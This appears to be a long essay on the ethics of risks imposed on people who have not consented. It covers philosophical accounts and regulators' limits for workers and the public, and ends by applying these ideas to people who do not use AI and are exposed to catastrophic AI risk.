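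Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, accepts that people have a claim against being harmed, even by accident, but doubts that they have a claim against being put at risk. In her example, a landowner throws a log onto a highway where a neighbour walks every morning, and the neighbour sees it in time. If throwing the log infringed the neighbour's claim, it may also have infringed the claim of someone in Hong Kong who could have flown home early and tripped over it. The risk also has no definite size, because the neighbour might have bruised himself, broken an arm or died. Thomson thinks Russian roulette is wrong simply because it imposes a high risk and nothing in the circumstances makes that permissible.

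Regulators avoid part of this difficulty by counting only deaths when they calculate individual risk. Thomson's explanation of Russian roulette is enough to support the argument about third parties, even if people have no claim against being put at risk. If imposing a serious risk is wrong unless something justifies it, consent is one possible justification, and anyone who imposes the risk without consent needs another.

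Smith proposes measuring risk by how much explanation the harm would need. The stranger's death in a game of Russian roulette would need no special explanation, however many revolvers there were, but his death because his neighbour made toast would. Smith thinks people have a right against harms that would be a normal outcome of an action, meaning that they would need no special explanation.

Smith's test separates roulette from toast, but used alone it would be a poor rule for industry. An explosion at a chemical works always needs an explanation, such as a failed valve, so under the test the neighbours might have no right against the risk of an explosion, even a fairly likely one. Smith mentions that the test could be combined with a probability threshold, which would cover this case.

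### Driving and the fair exchange of risks

The standard objection to the view that people have a strong claim against being put at risk is that it would rule out driving. Every trip puts pedestrians at some risk, and no driver could ask them all for permission. According to *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, most people think it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running someone over, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion.

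McCarthy answers that drivers do infringe other people's rights but may do so for a good enough reason, just as a dying man may take a stranger's medicine without asking. Smith objects that this gives rights too little weight, because wanting a slice of toast would then be a good enough reason to infringe one.

Nozick considers compensation instead. Drivers could pay everyone they put at risk, or only the people they hit. Because people who are killed can't use the money, he suggests that people could sell in advance the right to whatever their estates would receive. If the payment for a death were $5 million and a person's yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, that right would be worth at most $500 a year. But it would be enormously expensive to work out who has endangered whom, and by how much.

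The legal philosopher Charles Fried proposed a simpler exchange, in which people let others impose normal risks on them and gain the right to impose the same risks in return. Nozick points out that this is unfair to children, because a child killed by a car never gets to drive.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because most adults drive and the rest still depend on ambulances and deliveries. A fast road that runs through a poor district but serves only suburban commuters might not meet it, even if the road were no more dangerous than others. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) similarly looks for principles that respect the rights of both those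 who impose risks and those exposed to them.

Hansson's condition is the best reply to the driving objection, because it gives a regulator something to check when asking everyone is impossible. It also explains why a chemical works differs from a road, since people who live beside a road usually use roads themselves, but the neighbours of a chemical works don't run chemical plants. They may benefit from plants elsewhere, so the whole system could still be fair to them if they don't carry far more of the risk than others. A ceiling on individual risk is one way to ensure that they don't.

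Nozick makes a similar distinction. He thinks that if the public forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, it owes that person compensation, because driving is a normal and important part of almost everyone's life. But he thinks residents who stop a factory from using an unusually dangerous process don't owe its owner compensation.

### What consent can waive

Thomson holds that a person's claim against having a leg cut off, for instance, is simply a claim that others not do it. The person has this claim without needing to refuse anything, and consent ends it. If claims against risk work the same way, a plant's owner has to show that residents agreed to the plant or that something else justifies the risk, and residents don't have to show that they objected.

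The premise that consent waives the claim is plausible for mountaineering or ordinary work, but not for every bargain two adults might make. Sagoff imagines someone who accepts money for a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed. If he loses the gamble, whoever kills him has still committed murder.

Consent weakens the objection to imposing a risk, but it doesn't make a death less bad, so most of the reasons for preventing deaths remain. A climber who falls into a crevasse has no complaint against the person who sold him a sound rope, but the rescue service should still try to get him out.

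### Comparing complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists ask whether a policy could be justified to each person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is permissible only if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. Roughly, the person with the strongest complaint prevails, and many trivial complaints cannot outweigh a serious one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, repeats Scanlon's example of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Someone should rescue Jones however many millions of viewers are watching.

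When an action is risky, nobody knows beforehand who will have the serious complaint. Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, so they discount a complaint about death by the probability of dying. Ex post contractualists consider the complaints of whoever ends up dying.

Suppose a filter would remove a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 for each of the 1,000 people near a plant, and would cost each of the plant's million customers $10 a year. If a death again counts as a loss of $5 million, each resident's yearly risk counts as a loss of $50, which is more than any one customer would lose. An ex ante contractualist who refuses to add up the customers' losses would therefore require the filter. An ex post contractualist would probably require it too, since a resident who dies loses far more than $10. But the filter would cost $10 million a year and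 prevent on average one death a century, so each life saved would cost $1 billion. Refusing to add up small losses therefore seems extravagant here, even though it seems right in Jones's case.

Steuwer uses a series of cases by Michael Otsuka to separate the two approaches. A government can stop a deadly pathogen with a method that will certainly cost one man in Florida a leg, or with a method that endangers 40 million Californians. The Californian cases differ in how the danger reaches its victims:

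| Case | How Californians die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | a dust cloud kills the one person with a genetic predisposition | exactly 1 |
| Wheel | a giant roulette wheel picks one person at random | exactly 1 |
| Guns | each person faces a separate gun with a 1 in 40 million chance of firing | at least 1 with 63% probability, at least 2 with 26% |

As far as anyone can tell beforehand, each Californian's risk is 1 in 40 million in all three cases. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both Dust and Wheel. Steuwer would sacrifice it in Dust, because the person with the predisposition could object to certain death. He would permit the wheel, because nobody's chance of dying is higher than 1 in 40 million until it spins.

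Steuwer's view implies that a plant whose fumes kill only people with an undiagnosed heart condition would be harder to justify than a plant that might explode, even if the average resident's risk were the same. The Dutch method calculates risk for an average person at a given place, so it would not reflect this difference.

An ex ante complaint depends, roughly, on individual risk, while a limit on societal risk protects the eventual victims, whoever they are. A regulator who limits both is therefore close to the compromise Suikkanen proposes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, which is to count the harms people suffer as well as the risks they have to live under. Considering only the victims' complaints would be very restrictive, because almost any large activity eventually kills someone. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends ex post contractualism but concedes that it seems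 to prohibit many valuable activities.

Consent weakens a complaint on either approach. A paraglider who knew the danger can hardly object that others let him fly. A benefit can also weaken a complaint. A resident who gets a job and cheap electricity from a power station has less reason to reject it than a neighbour who gets neither, even if neither of them consented.

### Precaution beyond what the benefits justify

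Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, defends two standards in American law that can require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis. The feasibility standard requires reducing significant risks as far as possible without destroying the activity. The safe-level standard requires removing every significant risk, whatever it costs. Suppose the emissions of a small industry will kill four people over the lifetime of its plants, and a life again counts for $5 million:

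| Measure | Cost | Deaths prevented | Standards that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better seals | $4 million | 2 | all three |
| Filters | $30 million | 1 | feasibility and safe level |
| New process that would put the whole industry out of business | $400 million | 1 | safe level only |

In the table, the risk is assumed to remain significant until the last death has been prevented. Cost-benefit analysis supports the seals but not the filters, which would cost $30 million and save one life.

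Keating thinks cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were a single person. A driver deciding whether to pay for a safer car can sensibly weigh the cost against the protection, because both fall to the driver. When an industry omits filters, its owners and customers save money and other people die. This objection is close to the argument from consent, because the people who die, unlike the driver, cannot choose the trade-off.

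Keating (2005), in *Pricelessness and Life*, accepts that some trades of life for other goods are necessary, but thinks it fair to put lives in significant danger only for something comparably valuable. The paper discusses an example from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, the tunnel under Mont Blanc, which people built knowing that about one man would die for each kilometre. Calabresi concluded that societies do trade lives for convenience. Keating's standard is hard to apply to the tunnel, because it shortened the journey from Rome to Paris by a few hours for each traveller but was also important for European trade.

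The case for extra precaution is stronger when money cannot make up for the harm. In *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification* (2003), Keating argues that people who profit from a risk can compensate victims of minor injuries afterwards, but must treat people fairly at the time they impose a risk of death or severe disability. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues similarly that, when harms can be repaired but not compensated for, it is wrong to risk more of them than anyone could realistically repair.

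These arguments would also protect people who have consented. Keating notes that the feasibility standard applies mainly to workplaces, where people have at least partly agreed to the risk, and that the safe-level standard applies mainly to air, food and water. This difference fits the idea that consent matters, but his main reason for a strict limit is the severity of the injury.

The feasibility standard also oddly gives people who live near a profitable industry's plants more protection than people who live near a struggling industry's, because a profitable industry can spend more before its survival is in doubt. Keating quotes the legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, who conclude that no theory of well-being justifies the standard. Keating replies that its basis is fairness between people.

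### Saving the most lives for the money

If a death is equally bad no matter who chose the risk, a government should arguably spend money wherever it saves the most lives. Sagoff sets out this argument before rejecting it. Suppose benzene is equally dangerous at home and at work but costs a thousand times as much to remove from the workplace. A public that wants the most safety for its money would look irrational if it accepted benzene at home but insisted on removing it from the workplace.

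A stricter limit for third parties can lead to more deaths in the same way. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant that gives each of them a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year, and a regulator lowers the limit for third parties to 1 in a million. Complying costs $90 million and prevents 0.09 deaths a year, or 1.8 over the plant's remaining 20 years. If crash barriers designed for motorcyclists save one life for every $3 million, the same money would save 30 motorcyclists. Spending it on the plant instead would therefore result in about 28 more deaths. Anyone who knowingly makes that choice is valuing one resident's life as much as the lives of about 17 motorcyclists.

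Sagoff replies that people want not only safety but also autonomy, meaning control over the conditions in which they live. This explains why the public isn't simply confused, but it doesn't show that autonomy is worth 28 lives.

A better reply is that the owner of the plant owes the residents something he doesn't owe the motorcyclists, because he created the residents' risk. A man who owes his neighbour $1,000 can't give it to a charity instead, even if the charity would do more good with it. But this reply works less well if taxpayers pay for the improvement, because they did not create the risk. A government that spends their money on the plant needs a better reason for letting 28 more motorcyclists die.

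Lack of consent does not help a regulator choose between a stricter and a looser limit when both would put third parties at risk. Suppose a stricter limit delays a nuclear plant by five years, and a coal station whose smoke kills three people a year has to run in the meantime. The delay would kill 15 people who did not consent to the smoke. If the reactor would have killed fewer people, a regulator who cares about third parties should let it be built sooner.

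In *What Does Matter?*, Barbara Fried (2012) objects more generally to philosophers who reject such totals. She argues that they drew their principles from cases like the runaway trolley, and that these principles cannot settle whether people may do something useful that might harm someone not yet identified. She writes that such conduct accounts for virtually all harm to others apart from crime. She overstates the problem, since Hansson's condition and Keating's standards do apply to such conduct. But the $1 billion filter shows what can happen when a theory ignores totals altogether.

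### Hypothetical agreement and voting

One defence of saving the most lives is that everybody would have agreed to it in advance. Suppose a million people don't yet know which of them will live near the plant and which will ride motorcycles. The barriers would lower each person's chance of dying by 30 in a million, and the improvements to the plant would lower it by 1.8 in a million, so all of them would have reason to choose the barriers.

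Real residents already know where they live and have not made this agreement. Sagoff's objection to hypothetical payments for risk applies here too. Someone who says he would accept $50,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of enslavement has not given anyone the right to enslave him. Hypothetical agreement can still help show that a policy is fair, especially if everyone has a similar chance of gaining or losing by it, but it is weak evidence when the same few thousand people bear the risk every year.

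A vote at least involves a real decision. Sagoff prefers political choice to markets in risk because it lets citizens judge what would be good for the community, whereas a market reflects only what each would pay for his own safety. But suppose a town of 10,000 adults votes on a chemical plant that would lower everyone's taxes and endanger the 300 who live beside the site. The 300 vote against it and everyone else votes for it. Like the outvoted resident under the flight path, the 300 have not consented, and the majority can't waive their claim for them.

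Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides, and looking for troubling combinations of these roles. In this town, most of the people who decide will benefit without being exposed. If the town were voting on a dam that would supply everyone with water and endanger everyone equally, the three groups would be nearly the same and the vote would come much closer to consent, although children and people in the next town downstream would still have no say.

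Requiring every resident's consent would give each of them a veto over any plant. A majority may therefore reasonably decide whether and where to build one, but there should still be a limit on how much risk it can impose on the people who lose the vote.

### From a justification to a number

The arguments from rights and fairness support requiring a different kind of justification for involuntary risks more firmly than they support any fixed ratio between limits. If a climber knows the danger, his own judgment that the climb is worth it largely justifies the risk. The owner of a chemical works can't rely on his neighbours' judgment in that way, so he has to show that they share fairly in the benefits of the works and that he has taken the precautions he owes them. The voluntariness factor is the ratio of the risk that climbers choose to the risk that such an owner can justify. These arguments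 don't imply that it should be 1,000, or even that it should be the same for two different plants.

A stricter limit for third parties is often still warranted. They usually gain less than users, so the same risk is harder to justify to them. They also can't end their exposure when the danger becomes too great for them, so someone else has to set a limit.

But the limit for an involuntary risk can reasonably be higher than the limit for a voluntary one. Suppose a dam lowers the yearly risk of drowning for the people below it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the remaining risk is that the dam will fail. They did not choose the dam, but they have good reason to accept it if nobody can make it safer at a reasonable cost. If a few cheap bolts would make a fairground ride safer, a regulator could fairly set a much lower limit for the ride, even though everyone on it bought a ticket.

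## How safety regulators separate users, workers and the public

Regulators usually set lower limits for the public than for workers, and lack of consent is only one of the reasons. In most cases the limits differ by a factor of 2 to 50, far less than Starr's factor of 1,000. Behrens and Özcan found in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that government agencies set these limits for nuclear power and aviation, whereas AI developers mostly govern themselves.

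### British limits on individual risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides risks into three regions. It considers the highest risks unacceptable whatever the benefits. It calls the lowest risks "broadly acceptable", and these are very small compared with the other risks of life. A risk in between is tolerable only if whoever is responsible for it has reduced it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

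HSE suggests an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, whose exposure it describes as imposed for the benefit of society as a whole. A risk of 1 in 5,000 could therefore be tolerable for an employee at a chemical works but not for a resident next door. The lower boundary, below which a risk is broadly acceptable, is 1 in a million for both groups.

HSE justifies the lower boundary by comparing it with other risks, as Starr did with disease. Averaged over a lifetime, a person's chance of dying in a given year is about 1 in 100, so an extra 1 in a million makes very little difference. Electricity also poses a risk of about 1 in a million, and HSE points out that it saves many more lives than it takes.

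According to HSE, the upper limits "rarely bite". They reflect international agreements and are based on the activities that are hardest to control, so most British industries do much better. The tenfold ratio is therefore between the limits, and the ratio between actual risks can differ. If a firm has reduced its workers' risk to 1 in 50,000 and its neighbours' to 1 in a million, for example, the ratio is 20. HSE had also warned, in the nuclear document that ONR (the Office for Nuclear Regulation) now publishes, that other industries need not have precisely the same limits, because people arguably tolerate some risks more readily than others.

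### Accidents that kill 50 people or more

HSE has a separate criterion for societal risk. It regards the risk from a single major industrial activity as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is higher than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE derived this figure from Canvey Island, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

The plant described earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 200 of the 400 people in a village. Each villager's risk is therefore 1 in 20,000, half the limit for the public. The plant also meets the criterion for 50 deaths. But HSE expects analysts to extend the criterion to other numbers of deaths, and a common method is to lower the permitted probability in proportion. The limit for 200 deaths would then be 1 in 20,000, and the plant's risk would be twice that. If the village doubled in size, each person's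 risk would stay the same, but the plant's risk would be four times the limit for 400 deaths.

HSE proposed the criterion particularly for accidents where there is "some choice whether to accept the hazard or not", and gave the example of a chemical works that continues to operate next to a housing estate. Society has a choice because it could close the works, but the people on the estate may have had none. HSE also cautioned that the figure may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

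### Rocket launches

The British figures are guidance, but some limits on risk to the public are law. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches, and a company may launch only if it meets the FAA's *Safety criteria* (14 CFR 450.101). Each member of the public must face no more than a 1 in a million chance per launch of becoming a casualty, meaning being killed or seriously injured. The expected number of casualties among the whole public must be no more than one per 10,000 launches.

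The second limit usually matters more when many people are exposed. If 100 people each faced a 1 in a million risk, the expected number of casualties would already be 1 in 10,000. If a rocket endangered a million people, their average risk could be no more than 1 in 10 billion.

For "neighboring operations personnel", the individual limit is 1 in 100,000 and the collective limit is 2 in 10,000. *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), the Federal Register notice that proposed the rule, defines these personnel as members of the public who are on the launch site or an adjacent one. An engineer preparing another company's rocket would be an example. The tenfold difference is therefore between two groups from outside the launch company, one of which is there to work. The looser limit presumably allows work on a neighbouring pad to continue during a launch.

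Because the limits apply to each launch, they don't cap anyone's risk over a year. If a site launched 100 rockets a year and exposed the same resident to the maximum individual risk each time, that resident's yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000. A neighbouring engineer in the same position would have a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. These figures happen to match HSE's limits for the public and for workers, except that the FAA counts serious injuries as well as deaths.

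### The American nuclear safety goal

The NRC set its limits for reactors as a fraction of the risks people already face. Its 1986 policy has two numerical objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

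In the early 1980s, when the NRC developed the goals, it put the yearly risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 and the risk of fatal cancer at about 2 in 1,000. The objectives then work out as

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation of safety thresholds, notes that these baselines from the 1980s are still in use. Accidents killed more than 220,000 Americans in 2023, or about 6.6 in 10,000, largely because drug overdoses had become so common. Updating the baselines would therefore raise the limit for prompt deaths by about a third, although an increase in overdoses is no reason for a reactor's neighbours to accept more danger from the reactor.

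The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought that people living or working near a plant would then have no special concern about being close to it. It did not derive the figure from a voluntary risk or say that anything above 0.1% would be significant. The goals alone are not a sufficient basis for licensing a plant.

Both objectives apply to averages, which can hide large individual risks. Suppose 50,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor. If 500 of them have a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of fatal cancer from the plant and the rest have a risk of 1 in a million, the average is about 2 in a million and the plant meets the objective. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed limits on the risk to the most exposed individuals, which would protect those 500 people better. The NRC's first draft was weaker than the final policy because it averaged cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles.

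Nobody can measure a neighbour's risk directly, so engineers estimate it from the chance of an accident at the reactor. The advisory committee suggested keeping the chance of a core melt below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance that a melted core would lead to a large release below 1 in 10. Together these limits keep the chance of a large release below 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant would then meet the objective for prompt deaths if a large release had no more than a 1 in 20 chance of killing the average person within a mile.

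### Radiation doses

Radiation limits distinguish more groups than the other rules. They are set in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs exposed. Natural sources give most people two or three mSv a year. The yearly limit is 20 mSv for adult employees and 1 mSv for the public, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002), the record of the British Parliament. Regulations introduced in 2017 kept both figures.

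Until 2000 the British limits were 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public. The change raised the ratio from 10 to 20, although workers had not become freer to choose their jobs, nor neighbours less free to move. American limits are 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, a ratio of 50. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, had recommended reducing the limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv, but the NRC declined, citing its regulatory experience. The public limit is the same in both countries, so their ratios differ because of that decision about workers.

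The ICRP estimates the risk of fatal cancer at about 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv). On that estimate, a worker exposed at the British limit for a year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually dying of cancer from that exposure, which matches HSE's general limit. The chance is 1 in 20,000 for a year at the public limit and 1 in 400 for a year at the American limit for workers.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the NRC's reason for its limit. In its 2026 proposal to reform radiation protection, the NRC says it set the limit in 1991 so that workers' risk of fatal cancer from radiation would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. Few industries have a death rate as high as 1 in 400 workers a year, so the two risks are roughly equal only if most radiation workers receive much less than the limit.

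The rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) has helped keep them below the legal limits. The NRC now proposes to abolish it, arguing that some licensees treat it as a demand to reduce even tiny doses at any cost. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in July that the agency expected to finish the change in the coming months. The dose limits would stay the same, but they would matter much more if doses rose towards them, as critics may reasonably fear.

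Some exposures are exempt from the dose limits because people accept them for their own sake or for someone else's. Patients, for example, may need a large dose of radiation to treat a cancer. A parent who looks after a child during treatment with radioactive iodine is harder to classify, since the parent gets no medical benefit and is not a worker. The NRC proposes to let such caregivers volunteer for higher doses. This is the closest these regulations come to a pure voluntariness rule, since the public limit would protect the same parent if the same radiation came from a stranger's work.

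### Comparing the ratios with 1,000

The table gives the limits for workers and the public. The last two rows come from *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* and show the highest doses that British nuclear designers may normally allow from a single fault, on and off the site.

| Rule | Workers | Public | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, upper limit on risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 |
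| HSE, broadly acceptable risk of death | 1 in a million a year | 1 in a million a year | 1 |
| FAA, individual risk of a casualty | 1 in 100,000 per launch (neighbouring personnel) | 1 in a million per launch | 10 |
| FAA, expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 per launch (neighbouring personnel) | 1 in 10,000 per launch | 2 |
| British radiation limit | 20 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year | 20 |
| American radiation limit | 50 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year | 50 |
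| British nuclear fault, more often than once in 1,000 years | 20 mSv | 1 mSv | 20 |
| British nuclear fault, less often than once in 10,000 years | 500 mSv | 100 mSv | 5 |

The largest ratio is a twentieth of Starr's. Starr measured risk per hour, and doing the same here narrows the gap but does not close it. A worker is exposed for about 2,000 hours a year and a resident who is always at home for 8,760, so the hourly ratio is 4.4 times the yearly one. HSE's ratio of 10 becomes 44, and the American radiation ratio of 50 becomes about 220.

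Comparing workers with the public is an imperfect test of Starr's claim, because his voluntary activities were mostly pastimes, and people choose a job less freely than a skiing holiday. The ratio between skiers and the public could therefore be larger than the ratio of 10 between workers and the public. Neither HSE nor the FAA sets a maximum death rate for skiers, so they provide no figure for that comparison.

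### The Dutch policy factor

The Dutch engineer Han Vrijling and his colleagues did include sports. In the 1990s they proposed the Dutch scale of policy factors, which combine voluntariness with benefit and run from 0.01 for a factory's neighbours to 100 for mountain climbers. With β as the policy factor, their limit on individual risk is

P × D ≤ β × 10⁻⁴

For each of a factory's neighbours, the limit on the risk of being killed by an accident there is 1 in a million a year. This risk is the yearly probability of an accident multiplied by the probability that the accident kills that person. If an accident had a 1 in 10 chance of killing a particular neighbour, its probability could be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year.

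Dutch law also sets a limit of 1 in a million a year for homes near hazardous plants. The formula gives climbers a limit of 1 in 100 a year. This is 10,000 times the limit for a factory's neighbours, a ratio ten times Starr's factor, but the limit for climbers is only notional. The limit for car drivers, who have a β of 1, is 100 times the limit for neighbours.

Vrijling and his colleagues applied the same factor to societal risk. They proposed that, for all the installations of one kind in the Netherlands,

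E + 3σ ≤ β × 100

where E is the expected number of deaths a year and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year. Adding three standard deviations makes the rule stricter for rare disasters than for frequent small accidents with the same average toll. The figure of 100 deaths is specific to the Netherlands, and a larger country would need a larger one.

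Suppose there are 100 similar factories, and an accident at any of them would kill 100 people. With a β of 0.01, E + 3σ can be at most 1. If each factory has a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident each year, E is 0.001 and σ is about 0.32, so the total is about 0.95 and the factories just pass. If each accident had a 1 in 10 chance of killing a given neighbour, the limit on individual risk would allow accidents 100 times as often. Nearly all of the total comes from σ, which is proportional to the deaths per accident and to the square root of the accident's probability. If an accident would kill twice as many people, it must therefore be about a quarter as likely to meet the same limit.

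The formula shows how much weight a regulator gives to voluntariness and benefit together, but not how much weight they should have. Someone who thought that a factory's neighbours deserved only ten times more protection than drivers could set β at 0.1, and the formula would not show that this was wrong.

### Airline passengers and the people beneath them

Airline passengers choose to fly, but regulators protect them very strictly. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, FAA guidance requires a failure that would normally destroy an airliner to have a probability below 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

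This figure applies to each type of failure separately. Aviation authorities derived it from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, roughly a tenth of them caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. They set a target of 1 in 10 million per hour for all such failures together, assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the target by 100 to get 1 in a billion per hour for each.

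Whether passengers get more protection than a hazardous plant's neighbours depends on whether risk is measured by the year or by the hour. Someone who flies for 50 hours a year in aircraft that only just meet the target would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying from a system failure that year. That is 20 times lower than HSE's limit for the public, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. But a resident who is always at home and exposed to risk at that limit has an hourly risk of about 1 in 88 million, nearly nine times lower than the passenger's. Starr measured risk by the hour, so the strict airliner standard is a weaker counterexample to his claim than it first appears. It still shows that regulators do not accept a dangerous aircraft because passengers choose to fly.

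Regulators have good reasons to hold airliners to a strict safety standard. Passengers cannot inspect the hydraulics or judge the airline's mechanics, and a single failure can kill hundreds of them. Safety is also cheap when it is shared among so many people. An airliner that makes 50,000 flights with 150 passengers on each carries 7.5 million passengers, so spending an extra $1 million on its systems costs about 13 cents per passenger.

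Voluntariness alone cannot explain why the FAA has accepted a higher risk of equipment failure in small private aircraft than in airliners, because people choose to fly in both. For the simplest single-engine aeroplanes, FAA guidance has accepted a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in a million per hour, 1,000 times the rate for an airliner. A private pilot has more control than an airline passenger, but cost matters too. Backup systems would add a great deal to the price of a four-seat aircraft, and most accidents in small aircraft result from pilots' mistakes rather than equipment failures.

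American law relies much more on consent for private passengers on commercial spacecraft. The company must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe for carrying people, and they must sign a consent form. The FAA's numerical limits on risk to the public, including a limit of 1 in a million per launch for a person on the ground, do not cover passengers. The technology is too new to have an airliner's safety record, and a strict standard might prevent anyone from flying.

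British policy is to move people out of homes at the end of a runway where the yearly risk of death from a crash exceeds 1 in 10,000, and to prevent new development that would bring more people into areas where it exceeds 1 in 100,000. A resident with a risk of 1 in 20,000 may stay, although that is ten times the risk from system failures for the passenger who flies 50 hours a year. The comparison is rough, because the residents' limit is based on estimates of all crashes and the passengers' target only on faults in the aircraft. But it gives no sign that aviation regulators protect people on the ground 1,000 times more strictly than passengers.

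### Reasons for the differences

Consent influences these rules. HSE mentions that risks are imposed on the public when it explains its lower limit for them, and the NRC's proposal for caregivers depends on their willingness. But the rules can also override consent. British regulations on lead barred anyone under 18 from certain smelting and battery-making work, even if they wanted the job.

Regulators allow workers higher radiation doses than the public partly because employers can train workers, measure their doses and move them to other tasks. None of this is practical for everyone who lives nearby. According to the American Institute of Physics, the NRC's proposal would reinforce requirements to train workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and to monitor those who may receive more than 5 mSv. The NRC would also let companies apply for higher public limits on land where they can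 control who enters. Visitors there have not necessarily consented to a higher dose, but the company can limit their exposure by making them leave.

Compensation has less influence on risk limits than economists' theories of hazard pay might suggest. Workers are paid and most neighbours are not, which may partly explain why regulators treat them differently. But a well-paid reactor engineer and a badly paid cleaner at the same plant have the same dose limit. Vrijling's policy factor, β, accounts for benefit only by broad type of activity, so it is 0.01 for a factory's neighbours whether or not the owner pays them.

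Feasibility probably affects exposure limits more than workers' consent does. In 2001 HSE set maximum exposures for some dangerous substances at the level that was practicable in the jobs where control was hardest. Employers elsewhere had to keep exposure lower if they reasonably could. If engineers had found a cheap way to control one of these substances in the hardest jobs, HSE could have lowered its limit without any change in what workers had agreed to.

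The effect is clearest in HSE's advice on new housing near chemical works. HSE generally advises against significant developments where the yearly risk would exceed 10 in a million, does not object on safety grounds below 1 in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. For existing residents, the risk becomes unacceptable only above 100 in a million. Someone who buys a new house next to the works has chosen to live there, while an existing resident may have lived there before the works was built, so a rule based on voluntariness would give the existing resident more protection. HSE does the opposite because refusing planning permission costs relatively little, whereas making an existing works safer can be very expensive.

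## Whether non-users of AI should be protected like neighbours of a hazardous plant

The Health and Safety Executive can advise on housing near a chemical works because it can map the area at risk and see who lives there. This method does not work for an AI company, because distance makes no difference to most of the harm its systems could do. It is more useful to sort people by what they know about the risk, whether they have agreed to it, how much control they have over it and whether they can escape it.

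### Who is at risk from AI

A developer's staff see test results before anyone outside does, earn a salary for the work and can sometimes change how the company does it. Many are still worried. According to Landemore and Tang's essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Engineers who resign remain exposed to whatever the company goes on to build.

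Paying users choose the product and can easily cancel it. Their consent covers the ordinary risks of the service, such as a wrong answer or a leaked conversation. They understand even these risks only roughly, because not even the developer can predict everything a model will do. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that imperfectly informed consent can still be valid if institutions protect the person's autonomy. That seems right for a patient who agrees to an anaesthetic without knowing how it works, since the hospital has to employ a qualified anaesthetist and the patient can refuse. Applying the argument to a catastrophe would be a stretch, because somebody who pays $20 a month for help with emails has not agreed to the risk that the company's next model will help a terrorist start an epidemic.

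Other people deal with AI because an organisation has chosen it for them. A clerk may have to use it to keep her job, and a patient may not know that software read his scan before the doctor did. Either could go elsewhere, but how easily depends on how many other employers or hospitals are nearby. Finally, some people use no AI and deal with no organisation that does, as far as they know.

| Group | Knows of the risk | Consents | Has control | Can avoid ordinary harms | Can avoid a catastrophe |
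|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' staff | better than outsiders | to the work | some | by resigning | no |
| Paying users | partly | to the service | over their own use | by cancelling | no |
| Employees and patients of organisations that use AI | often not | seldom | very little | by changing job or hospital | no |
| Non-users | partly, from the news | no | no | mostly | no |

For ordinary harms, the groups differ in how voluntary their exposure is, much as airline passengers differ from people who live under a flight path, but they differ much less for a catastrophe. A regulator that judged each group by its lowest score would class everyone's exposure to a catastrophe as involuntary, including that of paying users. Developers' staff are the hardest group to classify because they help to create the risk, and so have less reason to complain about it, but can't escape it either.

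### Why refusing to use AI does not help

People can avoid dying in a skiing accident by giving up skiing. Giving up AI protects a person from acting on a chatbot's bad medical advice, but leaves them just as likely to die in an AI catastrophe. Similarly, a power station's neighbour who stops using electricity is still exposed to an accident at the plant.

A boycott might work if enough people joined it, but one person's refusal to use AI barely lowers the risk. Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and this chance is proportional to the number of users. If there are a billion users, one person quitting lowers the annual risk by 1 in a trillion.

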